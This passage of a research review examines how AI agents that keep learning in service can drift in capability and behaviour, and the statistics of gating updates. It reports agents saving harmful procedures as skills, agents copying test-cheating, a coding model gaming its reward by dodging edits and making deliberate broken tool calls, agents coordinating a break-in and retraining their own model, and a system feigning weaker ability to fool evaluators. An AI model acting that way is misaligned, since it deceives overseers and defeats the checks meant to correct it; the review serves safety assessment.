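A survey by Chen and colleagues, which draws on 683 papers, classifies such failures by where an influence is stored and which operation changes its role. In the experiments just described, sound advice became unsafe because the agent retrieved it in the wrong situation. An agent can also turn a harmful act into a standing procedure. Suppose a user has an agent set up an automatic upload of private files and save that setup as the standard configuration. When a later user asks only for the standard configuration, the agent sets up the upload too.

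Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, deliberately gave an agent this kind of experience. Each of their 25 sequences contained nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, in alternating blocks of three. The agent updated its skill library after each block. The researchers then deleted everything except the library and gave the agent three more harmless tasks in a new session, so any lasting effect must have come through the saved skills.

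They tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with up to six methods of writing skills, for a total of 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. EvoSkill led to harm on 25% to 31% of the final tasks, depending on the agent, while SkillOpt never did. Each combination faced only 75 final tasks, so one harmful run adds 1.3 percentage points to its harm rate, and a few of the 15 had rates barely above zero.

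The study had two controls. Agents that did not learn caused almost no harm on the final tasks. When the researchers let the agents keep learning but replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average harm rate was 1.5%, compared with 13.1% after exposure to the malicious tasks. This is good evidence that the malicious tasks caused most of the harm.

A few malicious tasks may be enough to increase harm. In two combinations the researchers examined more closely, harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The starting figure is surprisingly high compared with the 1.5% average in the harmless control, so the size of the increase over the first three tasks is uncertain.

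All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which carried out 44% to 65% of the malicious tasks without any learning, so the agents had many harmful successes to save. A model that refused more of these tasks would have given them fewer. Nobody knows how many malicious tasks occur in ordinary use.

Mao and colleagues also tested checks on skills, both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them. On OpenClaw, the checks cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version designed to preserve the useful parts of a skill came close to the original completion rate, with 5.3% harm. A filter based only on usefulness cut harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%, so ordinary quality control may remove many unsafe skills. The agents did not resume learning after the final test, and Chen and colleagues found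 little evidence anywhere on whether a repair still holds once an agent starts learning again.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a record of their work can also pick up habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

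When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Teams in the main experiment could see their teammates' submissions from the previous round and were also told, in one sentence of their instructions, that work passing the visible tests counts as accepted. In the first round, when there were no earlier submissions to see, 33% cheated. That sentence seems to explain the higher rate, because 30 of 68 agents working alone also cheated when they received it.

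Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheats in this experiment arose without prompting from the researcher, but in most of the others Vaid planted the first cheat to control what agents saw. One planted cheat in the record raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without the planted example and 86% with it, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate climbed from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

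Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Even when labelled as rejected, a cheat in the record shows other agents a method that works. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective, provided they came before the system had accepted the cheat. When the record was unlabelled and included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

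For capability drift, it matters most whether the habit outlasts the situation that produced it. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five.

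Larger networks gave similar results. In groups of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no warnings, cheating spread to 30% of agents within four rounds. It reached 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% of the others. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments therefore show that cheating spreads easily while agents can see it and can carry over to a new task within a conversation. They do not show that it survives in an agent's notes. An agent might keep the habit if its developer retrained it on accepted work, but these experiments involved no training.

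### Repeated measurement of dangerous abilities

A direct test for dangerous capability drift would measure the same harmful ability repeatedly as an agent accumulates experience. The closest studies concern hacking, where success is easy to check automatically.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far someone could improve a hacking agent with a small computing budget. In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B attempted 54 practice challenges. The researchers fine-tuned its model on the 33 successful attempts and tested it on 36 challenges it had not seen. After five training passes, it did better than the original model, whether it had one attempt or several. After ten, its solutions had become less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeated attempts. This is evidence that an agent's own successes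 can improve its hacking on new problems. However, the agent was deliberately practicing hacking, and the challenges came from a competition for high-school students.

The same study found that eight hours on one H100 chip, costing less than $36, could raise performance by more than 40% over a baseline of 58%. The best method revised the prompt after each failure and tried again, while the baseline agent had a single attempt, so much of this larger gain comes from elicitation.

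In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that diagnosed each failed attempt at a target and rewrote parts of their own scaffold before trying again. Across four open models and four sets of hacking tasks, these agents solved an average of 13.6 percentage points more targets than the original agents did in 16 independent attempts. One agent eventually solved a challenge that about 96% of 1,096 competing teams had failed to solve. However, the agents started afresh on every target, and the researchers did not test whether changes made for one target helped with new ones.

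The comparison with ACE, which kept one set of notes for many targets, is more relevant to lasting drift. With four attempts each, the agent with shared notes beat the original agent in only 6 of 16 combinations of model and test, and averaged about 2 points lower. General notes on hacking seem to transfer poorly between targets, at least with this method.

An assessor also cannot infer hacking ability from progress at ordinary programming. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared related models before and after further training. Training focused on coding sometimes improved their performance in hacking competitions and sometimes made it substantially worse. Training designed for security work raised three models' success by 6.7 to 13.0 points. A coding agent that learns from its daily work might therefore get better or worse at hacking.

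A brief search found no study that repeatedly measures an agent's dangerous abilities in biology or AI research as it gains experience. The risk report by Liu, Yu and colleagues places misevolution under "uncontrolled AI R&D", but its experiments on memory and tools measure unsafe behaviour, not research skill. *EverMine* (2026) describes a design in finance that would suit such a study. Two agents do investment research with the same resources and access to their own history, but only one can save new skills and tools for later use.

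The missing experiment on hacking would have an agent do ordinary work for weeks while testers periodically copy its state and give each copy the same dangerous tasks. The testers would need to record refusals separately from failures and run a second agent that does the same work without keeping what it learns. Larger tests would also help, because two of the hacking benchmarks that Fan and colleagues used contain only 33 and 40 tasks. Solving one more task raises the score by about 3 percentage points, so a slow drift of that size would be easy to miss.

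## Observations of systems that learn in service

Most public evidence about products that learn in service comes from the companies that sell them. Their reports show that a company can retrain a large model on its users' reactions several times a day, and that this changes the model's behaviour. There is much less evidence about capabilities, because the companies mostly measure how users react and seldom explain what they are comparing.

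### Retraining a coding model on live use

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. It first tried live retraining on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next change and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, making the suggestion earns on average

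0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, with the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users would have accepted about as many as before and rejected considerably fewer. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is closer to a change in propensity than in capability, although predicting what a user will reject is also a skill.

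Cursor then applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. Training adjusts all of the model's weights, and Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the scores have not declined significantly, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

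The tests act as an update gate, a check that a proposed change must pass before it goes into service. The gate is designed to stop Composer from getting worse at its job. A safety assessor would also want to know whether the model had got better at something dangerous, which a check for declines can't detect.

The short cycle keeps the training data fresh, which helps avoid the instability that Fallah and colleagues saw with old conversations. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, confirms in the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company updates the model every few hours, but he calls the process inefficient. Many chips sit idle while the system waits for new data.

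Live feedback is also noisier than simulated feedback. In a simulation, the software can run the same request 16 or 128 times and compare the results. With a live user, the model gets only one attempt, and if it fails, it is difficult to tell whether the model did badly or the request was unusually hard. Cursor therefore needs very large batches to average out these differences. Failed attempts also annoy users, so a model has to be good before live training can start. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing for the training, describes live training as a finishing touch.

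The scale is nonetheless far beyond that of the laboratory experiments, since Composer 2 has about a trillion weights.

### What Cursor's live trial measured

Cursor tested live retraining on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users got the retrained model and others did not. The retrained model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Latency, the delay before the model responds, fell by 10.3%.

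In an A/B test, both groups use the product at the same time, so a change in the kind of work programmers do that month affects them equally. The differences are therefore good evidence that retraining changed how the model served its users. But Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the margins of error or the number of updates between the two versions. They also do not say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Without these details, readers cannot work out how fast Composer was changing.

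The figures also don't measure capability directly. Users may complain less because the model is faster, and edits may last longer because the model attempts fewer difficult ones. Suppose Composer receives 80 easy requests, where 90% of its edits last, and 20 hard ones, where 40% do. If it edits in response to every request, 80 of the 100 edits last. If it avoids 5 of the hard requests, 78 of 95 last, or 82.1%. The rate has risen by 2.6% in relative terms, slightly more than in Cursor's trial, although the model is no better at any task. (The request numbers are invented.)

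### How the model gamed its reward

At one point, Composer learned to avoid difficult edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Editing rates would have fallen drastically, but Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues do not give editing rates for the two groups in the A/B test, so it is unclear whether avoidance contributed to the gain.

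Cursor had deliberately designed Tab's reward to encourage similar behaviour. It wanted fewer bad suggestions, and Tab risked nothing by making no suggestion. Much the same incentive was a fault in an agent whose job is to write code.

Composer's other exploit involved the tools it uses to read files or run commands. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so those examples could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Presumably training made ordinary failed attempts less likely but did not discourage broken calls, so the model made broken calls instead. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem.

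One argument is that reward gaming is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also more likely to be noticed. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. This seems right for programming, where bad code tends to fail sooner or later. It is less convincing for conversation, because a user may be happy with a bad answer.

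In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In its review, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

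OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Because OpenAI chose to release this update, it does not count as drift in the sense used here. However, a system that retrained itself on the same ratings every few hours could develop the same fault without anyone deciding to release it. An A/B test based on users' approval would probably favour the worse version.

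### Live retraining after SpaceX bought Cursor

Jackson and colleagues described Composer around March 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). By early December it had renamed the product Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026). It is unclear whether the company still retrains a model on live use every few hours. Cursor did not mention the practice when it announced the sale, and there seems to be no public statement that it has stopped.

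The company still values its users' data. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, partly on trillions of tokens recording how developers work with agents. But training a new model on stored records is different from continually updating one in service. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention live updates. Simulated work had also become more important to Cursor before the sale. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May, as for Composer 2.

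Weak evidence suggests that the new owner favours learning from feedback. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a shop's blog, reports Elon Musk's promise in February that Grok would improve every week based on real use. Engineers could just as well produce weekly improvements by reading complaints and training a new version by hand.

If live retraining continues, the cycle has probably become longer. Jackson and colleagues relied on users who responded within an hour of an edit. Grok 4.7's training emphasised problems that take many hours, and a five-hour cycle can't use the outcome of a task that hasn't finished. Cassano expected to lengthen the cycle for this reason. Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organisations. If it released them, one assessment of Composer would no longer cover every customer's model.

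### Learned rules and "dreaming"

Storage-based learning is easier to add to a product, because the developer does not have to change the weights. Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, looks for bugs in proposed changes to a program. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* introduced a learning feature in April 2026, and Michael Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* explains how it works. Bugbot collects developers' votes on its comments, their replies, and the problems it missed that human reviewers found. It uses this feedback to write candidate rules, which it evaluates against new proposed changes. A rule that gathers enough support becomes active and affects later reviews, and Bugbot can disable it if the feedback turns negative. Users can also edit or delete rules.

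When a product that learns in service improves, the learning may not be the cause. In July 2025, developers fixed 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported before merging the code change. By the time of Zhao's account, the figure was 78%. Zhao attributes all the improvement up to then to offline experiments, in which engineers changed Bugbot and kept the changes that helped, rather than to learning from feedback.

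The learned rules were probably still too few to matter much. About 110,000 code repositories had learning turned on, and Bugbot had written about 44,000 rules. If each rule belongs to one repository, at least 60% of the repositories had no learned rules.

Anthropic offers a more general form of this in Claude Managed Agents, its service for developers who build and run agents. Each agent saves notes as it works. A scheduled process called dreaming then reads past sessions and the stored notes to find patterns that a single agent might miss. These include recurring mistakes, procedures that several agents have arrived at separately, and preferences shared across a team. Dreaming reorganises the memory accordingly, so one agent's experience can affect how others work. The developer either reviews the changes first or has them applied automatically. Anthropic released dreaming in May 2026 as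 a research preview, and developers had to request access.

Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, when Harvey's agents used dreaming to remember things such as workarounds for particular file types. This gain is much larger than most in the controlled experiments on memory, but Anthropic's report includes no baseline, task description or control group.

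Because completion rates can't exceed 100%, a sixfold rise means that Harvey's agents initially completed at most about 17% of the tasks. Without the baseline, we can't tell whether the rate rose from 15% to 90%, which would make the product far more useful, or from 2% to 12%, which would leave it failing most of the time. A very low baseline may also mean that one obstacle was blocking many tasks. For example, if the agents couldn't open a common type of file, most of the gain might have come from a single note explaining how to do so, which an engineer could have written on the first day.

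It is also unclear what Harvey compared. The earlier agents may have had no memory, or ordinary memory without dreaming. Harvey may also have changed other parts of its system between the two tests, for instance by adding the grader that Anthropic announced on the same day as dreaming. The grader checks an agent's work and sends it back for another try, and Anthropic found that it alone raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise its most successful customer.

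Harvey could have settled most of this by running the same tasks several times with dreaming on and several times with it off, changing nothing else, and publishing both rates. A longer trial would also be useful, because dreaming resembles the repeated consolidation that did harm in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and Anthropic's announcement includes no results from many rounds of it.

### Memory in consumer assistants

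Far more people encounter memory in ordinary chat products. ChatGPT became able to draw on a user's past conversations in April 2025, at first only for paying customers. Google and Anthropic added comparable features to Gemini and Claude that year. These features mostly store facts about the user, such as their job, preferred writing style or current project.

Such facts probably have little effect on how well an assistant does on most hard tasks. They could matter more for someone who works on the same problem for months, because that person would no longer need to explain the background. Changes in propensity may be more common than changes in capability. In its review of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

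Memory in consumer AI products is relatively easy to study from outside because users can turn it off. A researcher could give the same tasks to an account with a year of history, first with memory on and then with it off. Each account would be only one case, so the researcher would need many volunteers with different habits.

### Learning that nobody planned

Agents can also acquire shared experience without a memory feature. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board over several days to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking part in a test rather than serving customers, but the board gave them a common store of information.

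The security company Irregular reported in September 2026 that agents had retrained their own model during maintenance work. If agents can start training runs, a developer's schedule of planned updates is no longer a complete record of how the weights have changed.

### What outsiders can observe

An outsider who ran the same tests every week on a product like Composer would find it difficult to interpret any trend in the results. With an update every five hours, a single model name could cover 144 versions in a month. During an A/B test, two people using the product at the same moment may get different models. The developer may also change the scaffold between tests, and an outsider usually can't rerun an old snapshot to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

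Cassano reports that models in training can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated, and then try tricks that might earn a better reward. If a deployed model can also recognise a benchmark, its score may not reflect how it behaves for customers.

Public records avoid this problem because they come from real work. Zhao's team used public code repositories to measure how often developers fixed the bugs that Bugbot and five competing products had reported. They examined 50,310 proposed changes for Bugbot and between 11,419 and 33,487 for each competitor, and had a language model judge whether developers had dealt with each comment. The competitors' rates ranged from 31% to 63%. Cursor had no inside access to those products, so an independent researcher could repeat the measurement every month. The resulting trend would show changes in performance but not their cause, and as Bugbot's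 history shows, people could easily credit learning for improvements that engineers had made.

A better source would be a series of capability scores from the provider, measured on the same test while the system learns. Cursor does not appear to publish one for Composer, and Anthropic's announcement of dreaming does not appear to include one. Other providers may publish such a series, but none of the cases described here includes one. Cursor does publish a score for each named release, given as the percentage of tasks solved, as in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026).

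| Release | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

These are large improvements, but the report attributes Composer 2's gains to further pre-training and to reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. One score per release is not enough to show how live updates changed Composer 1.5 while it was in service.

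Cursor also revises CursorBench as programmers' work changes, and the third version's tasks are more than twice as large as those in the first. Composer 2's 61.3% comes from that third version. Grok 4.7 later scored 46.3% on version 4.0 and 48.6% on version 4.1, but these lower scores do not mean that it is weaker than Composer 2. To show drift, a provider would have to keep using an old version of its test alongside the new one.

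Cursor probably has much of the necessary data, because it runs CursorBench on each new version before release. Jackson and colleagues publish a chart of Composer's training score over successive versions, but that score tracks the reward, and Composer learned two ways to avoid losing reward without getting better at writing code.

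## What mathematics can guarantee about a system that keeps learning

A provider that published a capability score for every version would show how its system had changed so far. A safety assessor also needs to know how far the system could change before the next assessment. Most of the useful results that researchers have proved about self-updating systems are about keeping a system from getting worse. With suitable tests, an operator can limit the risk of adopting a harmful update over thousands of updates. No comparable method can guarantee that a system will stay below a dangerous level of ability.

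### Certifying a snapshot and certifying a process

Earlier, C(z, e) stood for the score of a system in state z under elicitation e. Let c(z) be the highest score that anyone could get from the system within a stated budget of money, time and computing. Before release, an assessor wants to establish that

c(z₀) < T

where z₀ is the snapshot and T is a threshold, such as 60% of the tasks on a hacking test. This claim concerns a single object, which the assessor can copy, store and test repeatedly.

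For a system that keeps learning, the corresponding claim is

P(max c(z_t) < T, for t = 0, 1, …, H) ≥ 1 − δ

Here z_t is the state after t updates, and H is the number of updates the certificate covers. The maximum is the highest capability the system reaches over those updates. P is a probability because experience and training both involve chance, and δ is the accepted risk that the claim is false, such as 5%.

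The second claim makes sense only for a specified update rule and class of experiences. Nobody could certify an agent against every possible experience, since a user might paste a complete attack plan into the agent's notes.

Claiming that a system will stay below a capability threshold in every future state is much stronger than claiming that it is below the threshold now. The assessor can't test the future states, because they don't exist yet and most possible ones never will. Suppose a system goes through 1,752 versions, each with a 99.9% chance of being below the threshold. If these chances were independent, the probability that every version stayed below it would be 0.999¹⁷⁵², or 17%. Successive versions resemble one another, so the true probability is likely higher, but the assessor would have to show how much higher.

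### How small permitted changes add up

An update gate usually compares a new version with the one it would replace, and tolerates a small loss because test scores are noisy. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies what happens when a gate does this many times. It considers diagnostic software that a manufacturer updates under a change plan approved in advance.

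Let s_k be the score of version k, and let ε be the tolerated loss. The gate accepts a version if

s_k ≥ s_(k−1) − ε

After K accepted updates, the only guarantee is

s_K ≥ s_0 − Kε

With a tolerance of 1 point, a system could lose 30 points over 30 updates even though each update passed. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". It can happen when they check only that each new drug is not much worse than the previous one.

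In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set a tolerance of 5 points on each of two measures, the share of sick patients the software identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the last on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update looked like a reasonable trade-off, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A gate that compared each version only with the previous one let both measures fall well below their starting levels.

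Comparing every version with the original removes K from the formula, so the permitted loss stays at ε. However, this gate lets a system lose everything it has gained since release. For this reason, the gate did badly in a simulation where versions first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. Feng and colleagues recommend policies that require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. These policies prevented bio-creep, although simply comparing each new version with the last one gave the best average performance in the second simulation.

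The same algebra applies to dangerous abilities, with the sign reversed. If each update is allowed to raise a hacking score by up to ε over the previous version, K updates can raise it by up to Kε. The original snapshot is clearly the right reference here, because the decision to release the system was based on it. Using the original allows the system to lose skills it gained after release, but losing hacking skills is not a problem.

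### A year of updates every five hours

Cursor's five-hour cycle, if it ran all year, would produce 365 × 24 / 5 = 1,752 versions. Suppose the developer compares each version with the last, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Even if nothing ever changed, the developer could expect

1,752 × 0.05 ≈ 88

false alarms a year, or about one every four days. Staff would probably stop taking them seriously. Dividing the 5% by 1,752 would keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%, but each test could then raise a false alarm only once in about 35,000 times. Such a strict test misses more of the real changes.

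Suppose that each update raises a system's success rate on tasks that test a dangerous ability by 0.01 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. After 1,752 updates, the total gain would be 17.5 points. No ordinary test could rule out such a small gain from a single update. If the system solves about half the tasks, detecting the gain 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would take roughly 310 million tasks per version.

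An assessor could detect that gain by comparing the last version with the original, using about 100 tasks for each version. If the assessor made this comparison after every update and divided the error rate by 1,752, fewer than 400 tasks would be enough to detect a gain of that size. For slow drift, the choice of reference therefore matters far more than the size of the test. The comparison is possible only if the developer keeps the original snapshot and can still run it.

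The example assumes that every update has an effect in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to add or subtract 0.01 points, the typical total change after a year would be 0.01 × √1,752, or about 0.4 points. Live retraining may be closer to the example, because the same reward shapes every update.

### Error budgets

A correction to a well-known paper shows how easily repeated error can escape notice. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed a method for improving a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The user picks a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and the probability that the method returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ.

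The paper also gave a bound of 2δ on the probability of ever adopting a bad policy over k rounds of using the method. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. At δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

The usual remedy is an error budget. The operator fixes a total risk δ for the whole process and gives test k a share α_k, so that the shares never add up to more than δ. Then

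P(at least one bad update accepted) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

This holds even when later updates depend on earlier ones, provided each test is valid given what has happened so far. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, suggest setting α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)], which works for any number of tests. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the tenth gets 0.045%, and the 1,752nd gets less than 0.000002%.

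### Tests that can stop at any time

Operators also want to look at results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. With an ordinary test, this raises the false positive rate. Someone who runs a test at the 5% significance level at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first positive result, will find a difference about 14% of the time when there is none.

Tests valid at any stopping time avoid this problem by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and runs the new and old versions on the same tasks. If only the new version solves a task, the stake grows by a fraction λ. If only the old version solves it, the stake shrinks by λ. Other tasks leave it unchanged. After W wins and L losses, the stake is

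M = (1 + λ)^W × (1 − λ)^L

If the new version is no better, the bets don't make money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the stake M ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore check M after every task and accept the new version as soon as M reaches 1/α.

Suppose the new version wins 60% of the tasks on which the two versions differ, and λ = 0.2. On average, log M grows by about 0.020 per such task. Under the schedule above, M must reach 40 in the first test, which takes about 180 such tasks, and 61 million in the 1,752nd, which takes about 890. The number of tasks required grows much more slowly than the error allowance shrinks, so a long-lasting guarantee is practical when improvements are large.

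A test may be unlikely to accept a small improvement. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting an update that wins 55% of tasks and loses 45%, with at most 512 tasks per test. The chance was 29% at a 5% error rate, but under 5% at the lower rate allowed for the tenth test. No test could have had more than a 15% chance at that lower rate with so few tasks.

Testing several candidates together can reduce the amount of testing needed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, run all the candidates on the same tasks in the same random order, so they need each of the current version's results only once. They also use results from earlier rounds to predict new ones. In six recorded runs of a model rewriting its own instructions, this method led to a correct decision in every round, using an average of 19.4% of the possible test results. The guarantee covers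 performance only on that fixed set of tasks, not on users' future requests.

### From Gödel machines to statistical gates

The strongest guarantee for a system that rewrites itself would be a proof that each change is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) proposes the Gödel machine, which requires such a proof before it changes itself. The proof must show that the change is useful by the machine's current goals, so the machine can't simply adopt easier ones. It also can't make an improvement that it can't prove useful. For a large neural network, this would rule out almost every improvement, since nobody can write down a precise enough model of the network and its surroundings.

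Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and an error budget. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change improves performance on a fixed measure. The evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget must stay out of the system's reach. The Darwin agent that deleted its detector's markers shows why this condition matters.

In one experiment, the gate controlled the settings of a small numerical program over 2,000 runs. When a quick check on eight tasks was the only requirement, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the full gate, no runs did, and final success was 77.7% instead of 75.8%. However, the gate needed about nine times as many comparisons, and an ordinary 5% test of each change, with no overall budget, worked equally well with fewer comparisons. In further simulations, the budget reduced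 errors, but almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, not harmful ones. The budget also kept out some useful changes, reducing the average number accepted per run from 5.4 to 5.0 in one setting, and final performance was lower in all four settings.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a system with a permanent error budget will accept only a finite number of changes, however long it runs, if the strength of the evidence available to each test has a fixed limit. Feng and colleagues avoid this by applying the budget to a moving window, so the operator regains the allowance used on old tests, but the guarantee then covers only that window.

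Another solution is to limit the share of accepted updates that are bad, instead of the chance of accepting even one bad one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares a gate called TRUST with a greedy gate that accepts any update that scores higher on a sample of tasks. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, 45.6% of the updates that the greedy gate accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. Two stricter gates based on Wu and colleagues' method together accepted only three updates across all their runs.

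The difference in final performance was much smaller. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average, and the greedy gate gained 23.6. Most of the greedy gate's mistakes must therefore have been small, or later updates made up for them.

TRUST's formal guarantee is also weaker than its results suggest. With the settings in the experiment, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose 10 points or more. Smaller losses don't count as errors, and TRUST compares each update with the current version, so bio-creep can occur here too. For example, three accepted updates in a row could each lose 9 points without any of them counting as an error.

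*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that gains can accumulate in a similar way. Each accepted update has a guaranteed minimum gain. If the error rates of all the tests add up to no more than a set limit, the final system is better than the first by at least the sum of these minimum gains.

This result assumes that users' tasks stay the same, and the guaranteed gain shrinks as those tasks change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier protection against bio-creep has the same limitation, since it holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A coding assistant's users adopt new languages and give it harder work over time, so the assumption will rarely hold for a whole year.

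### Why there is no matching upper bound

All these gates accept an update on evidence that a score is high enough. To contain a dangerous ability, an assessor needs evidence that a score is low enough. The statistics work in both directions, so a gate could use the same methods to reject updates that raise a measured hacking score. The difficulty lies in what the score measures. For any elicitation e within the budget,

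C(z, e) ≤ c(z)

because c(z) is by definition the highest score that anyone could obtain. A success shows that the system has an ability. A failure may only show that the testers didn't find the right approach. To get an upper bound, the assessor needs a number g, the elicitation gap, for which

c(z) ≤ C(z, e) + g

No test result supplies g, and it can be large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.5 points higher in an evolved scaffold than in the original one. For a learning system, g must also hold for every future state. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the measured score stays at 35% all year, but the gap grows from 15 points to 30 because the system has learned skills the old test doesn't elicit. The system's actual capability then rises from 50% to 65%, crossing the threshold.

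*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish capability figures as lower bounds and describe the elicitation they used.

Better testing can shrink the gap, but there may be a limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that a system at least as discerning as its evaluator can, in principle, behave exactly like a weaker one. Similarly, a person who can't distinguish red from green will eventually fail a test that depends on the difference, but a person with normal vision can fail it deliberately by treating the two colours as the same, and an evaluator can't detect the pretence from the answers alone.

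The theorem concerns the ability to distinguish between inputs, which a task may require but which isn't enough to complete it. It doesn't show that current models can carry out such an imitation, or that they try to. It also assumes that the system carries nothing over from one question to the next, so testers could apply it to a learning agent only if they restored the same snapshot before each question. Within these limits, it implies that a safety argument based only on behaviour must assume that the system is cooperating.

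More narrowly, tests can support upper bounds on how often a system gives harmful answers to a particular kind of request. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of 299 harmless answers in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. To keep the total chance of error at 5% over 1,752 versions, a tester would need about 1,040 harmless answers in a row from each version, or about 1.8 million a year. A large developer could probably automate this.

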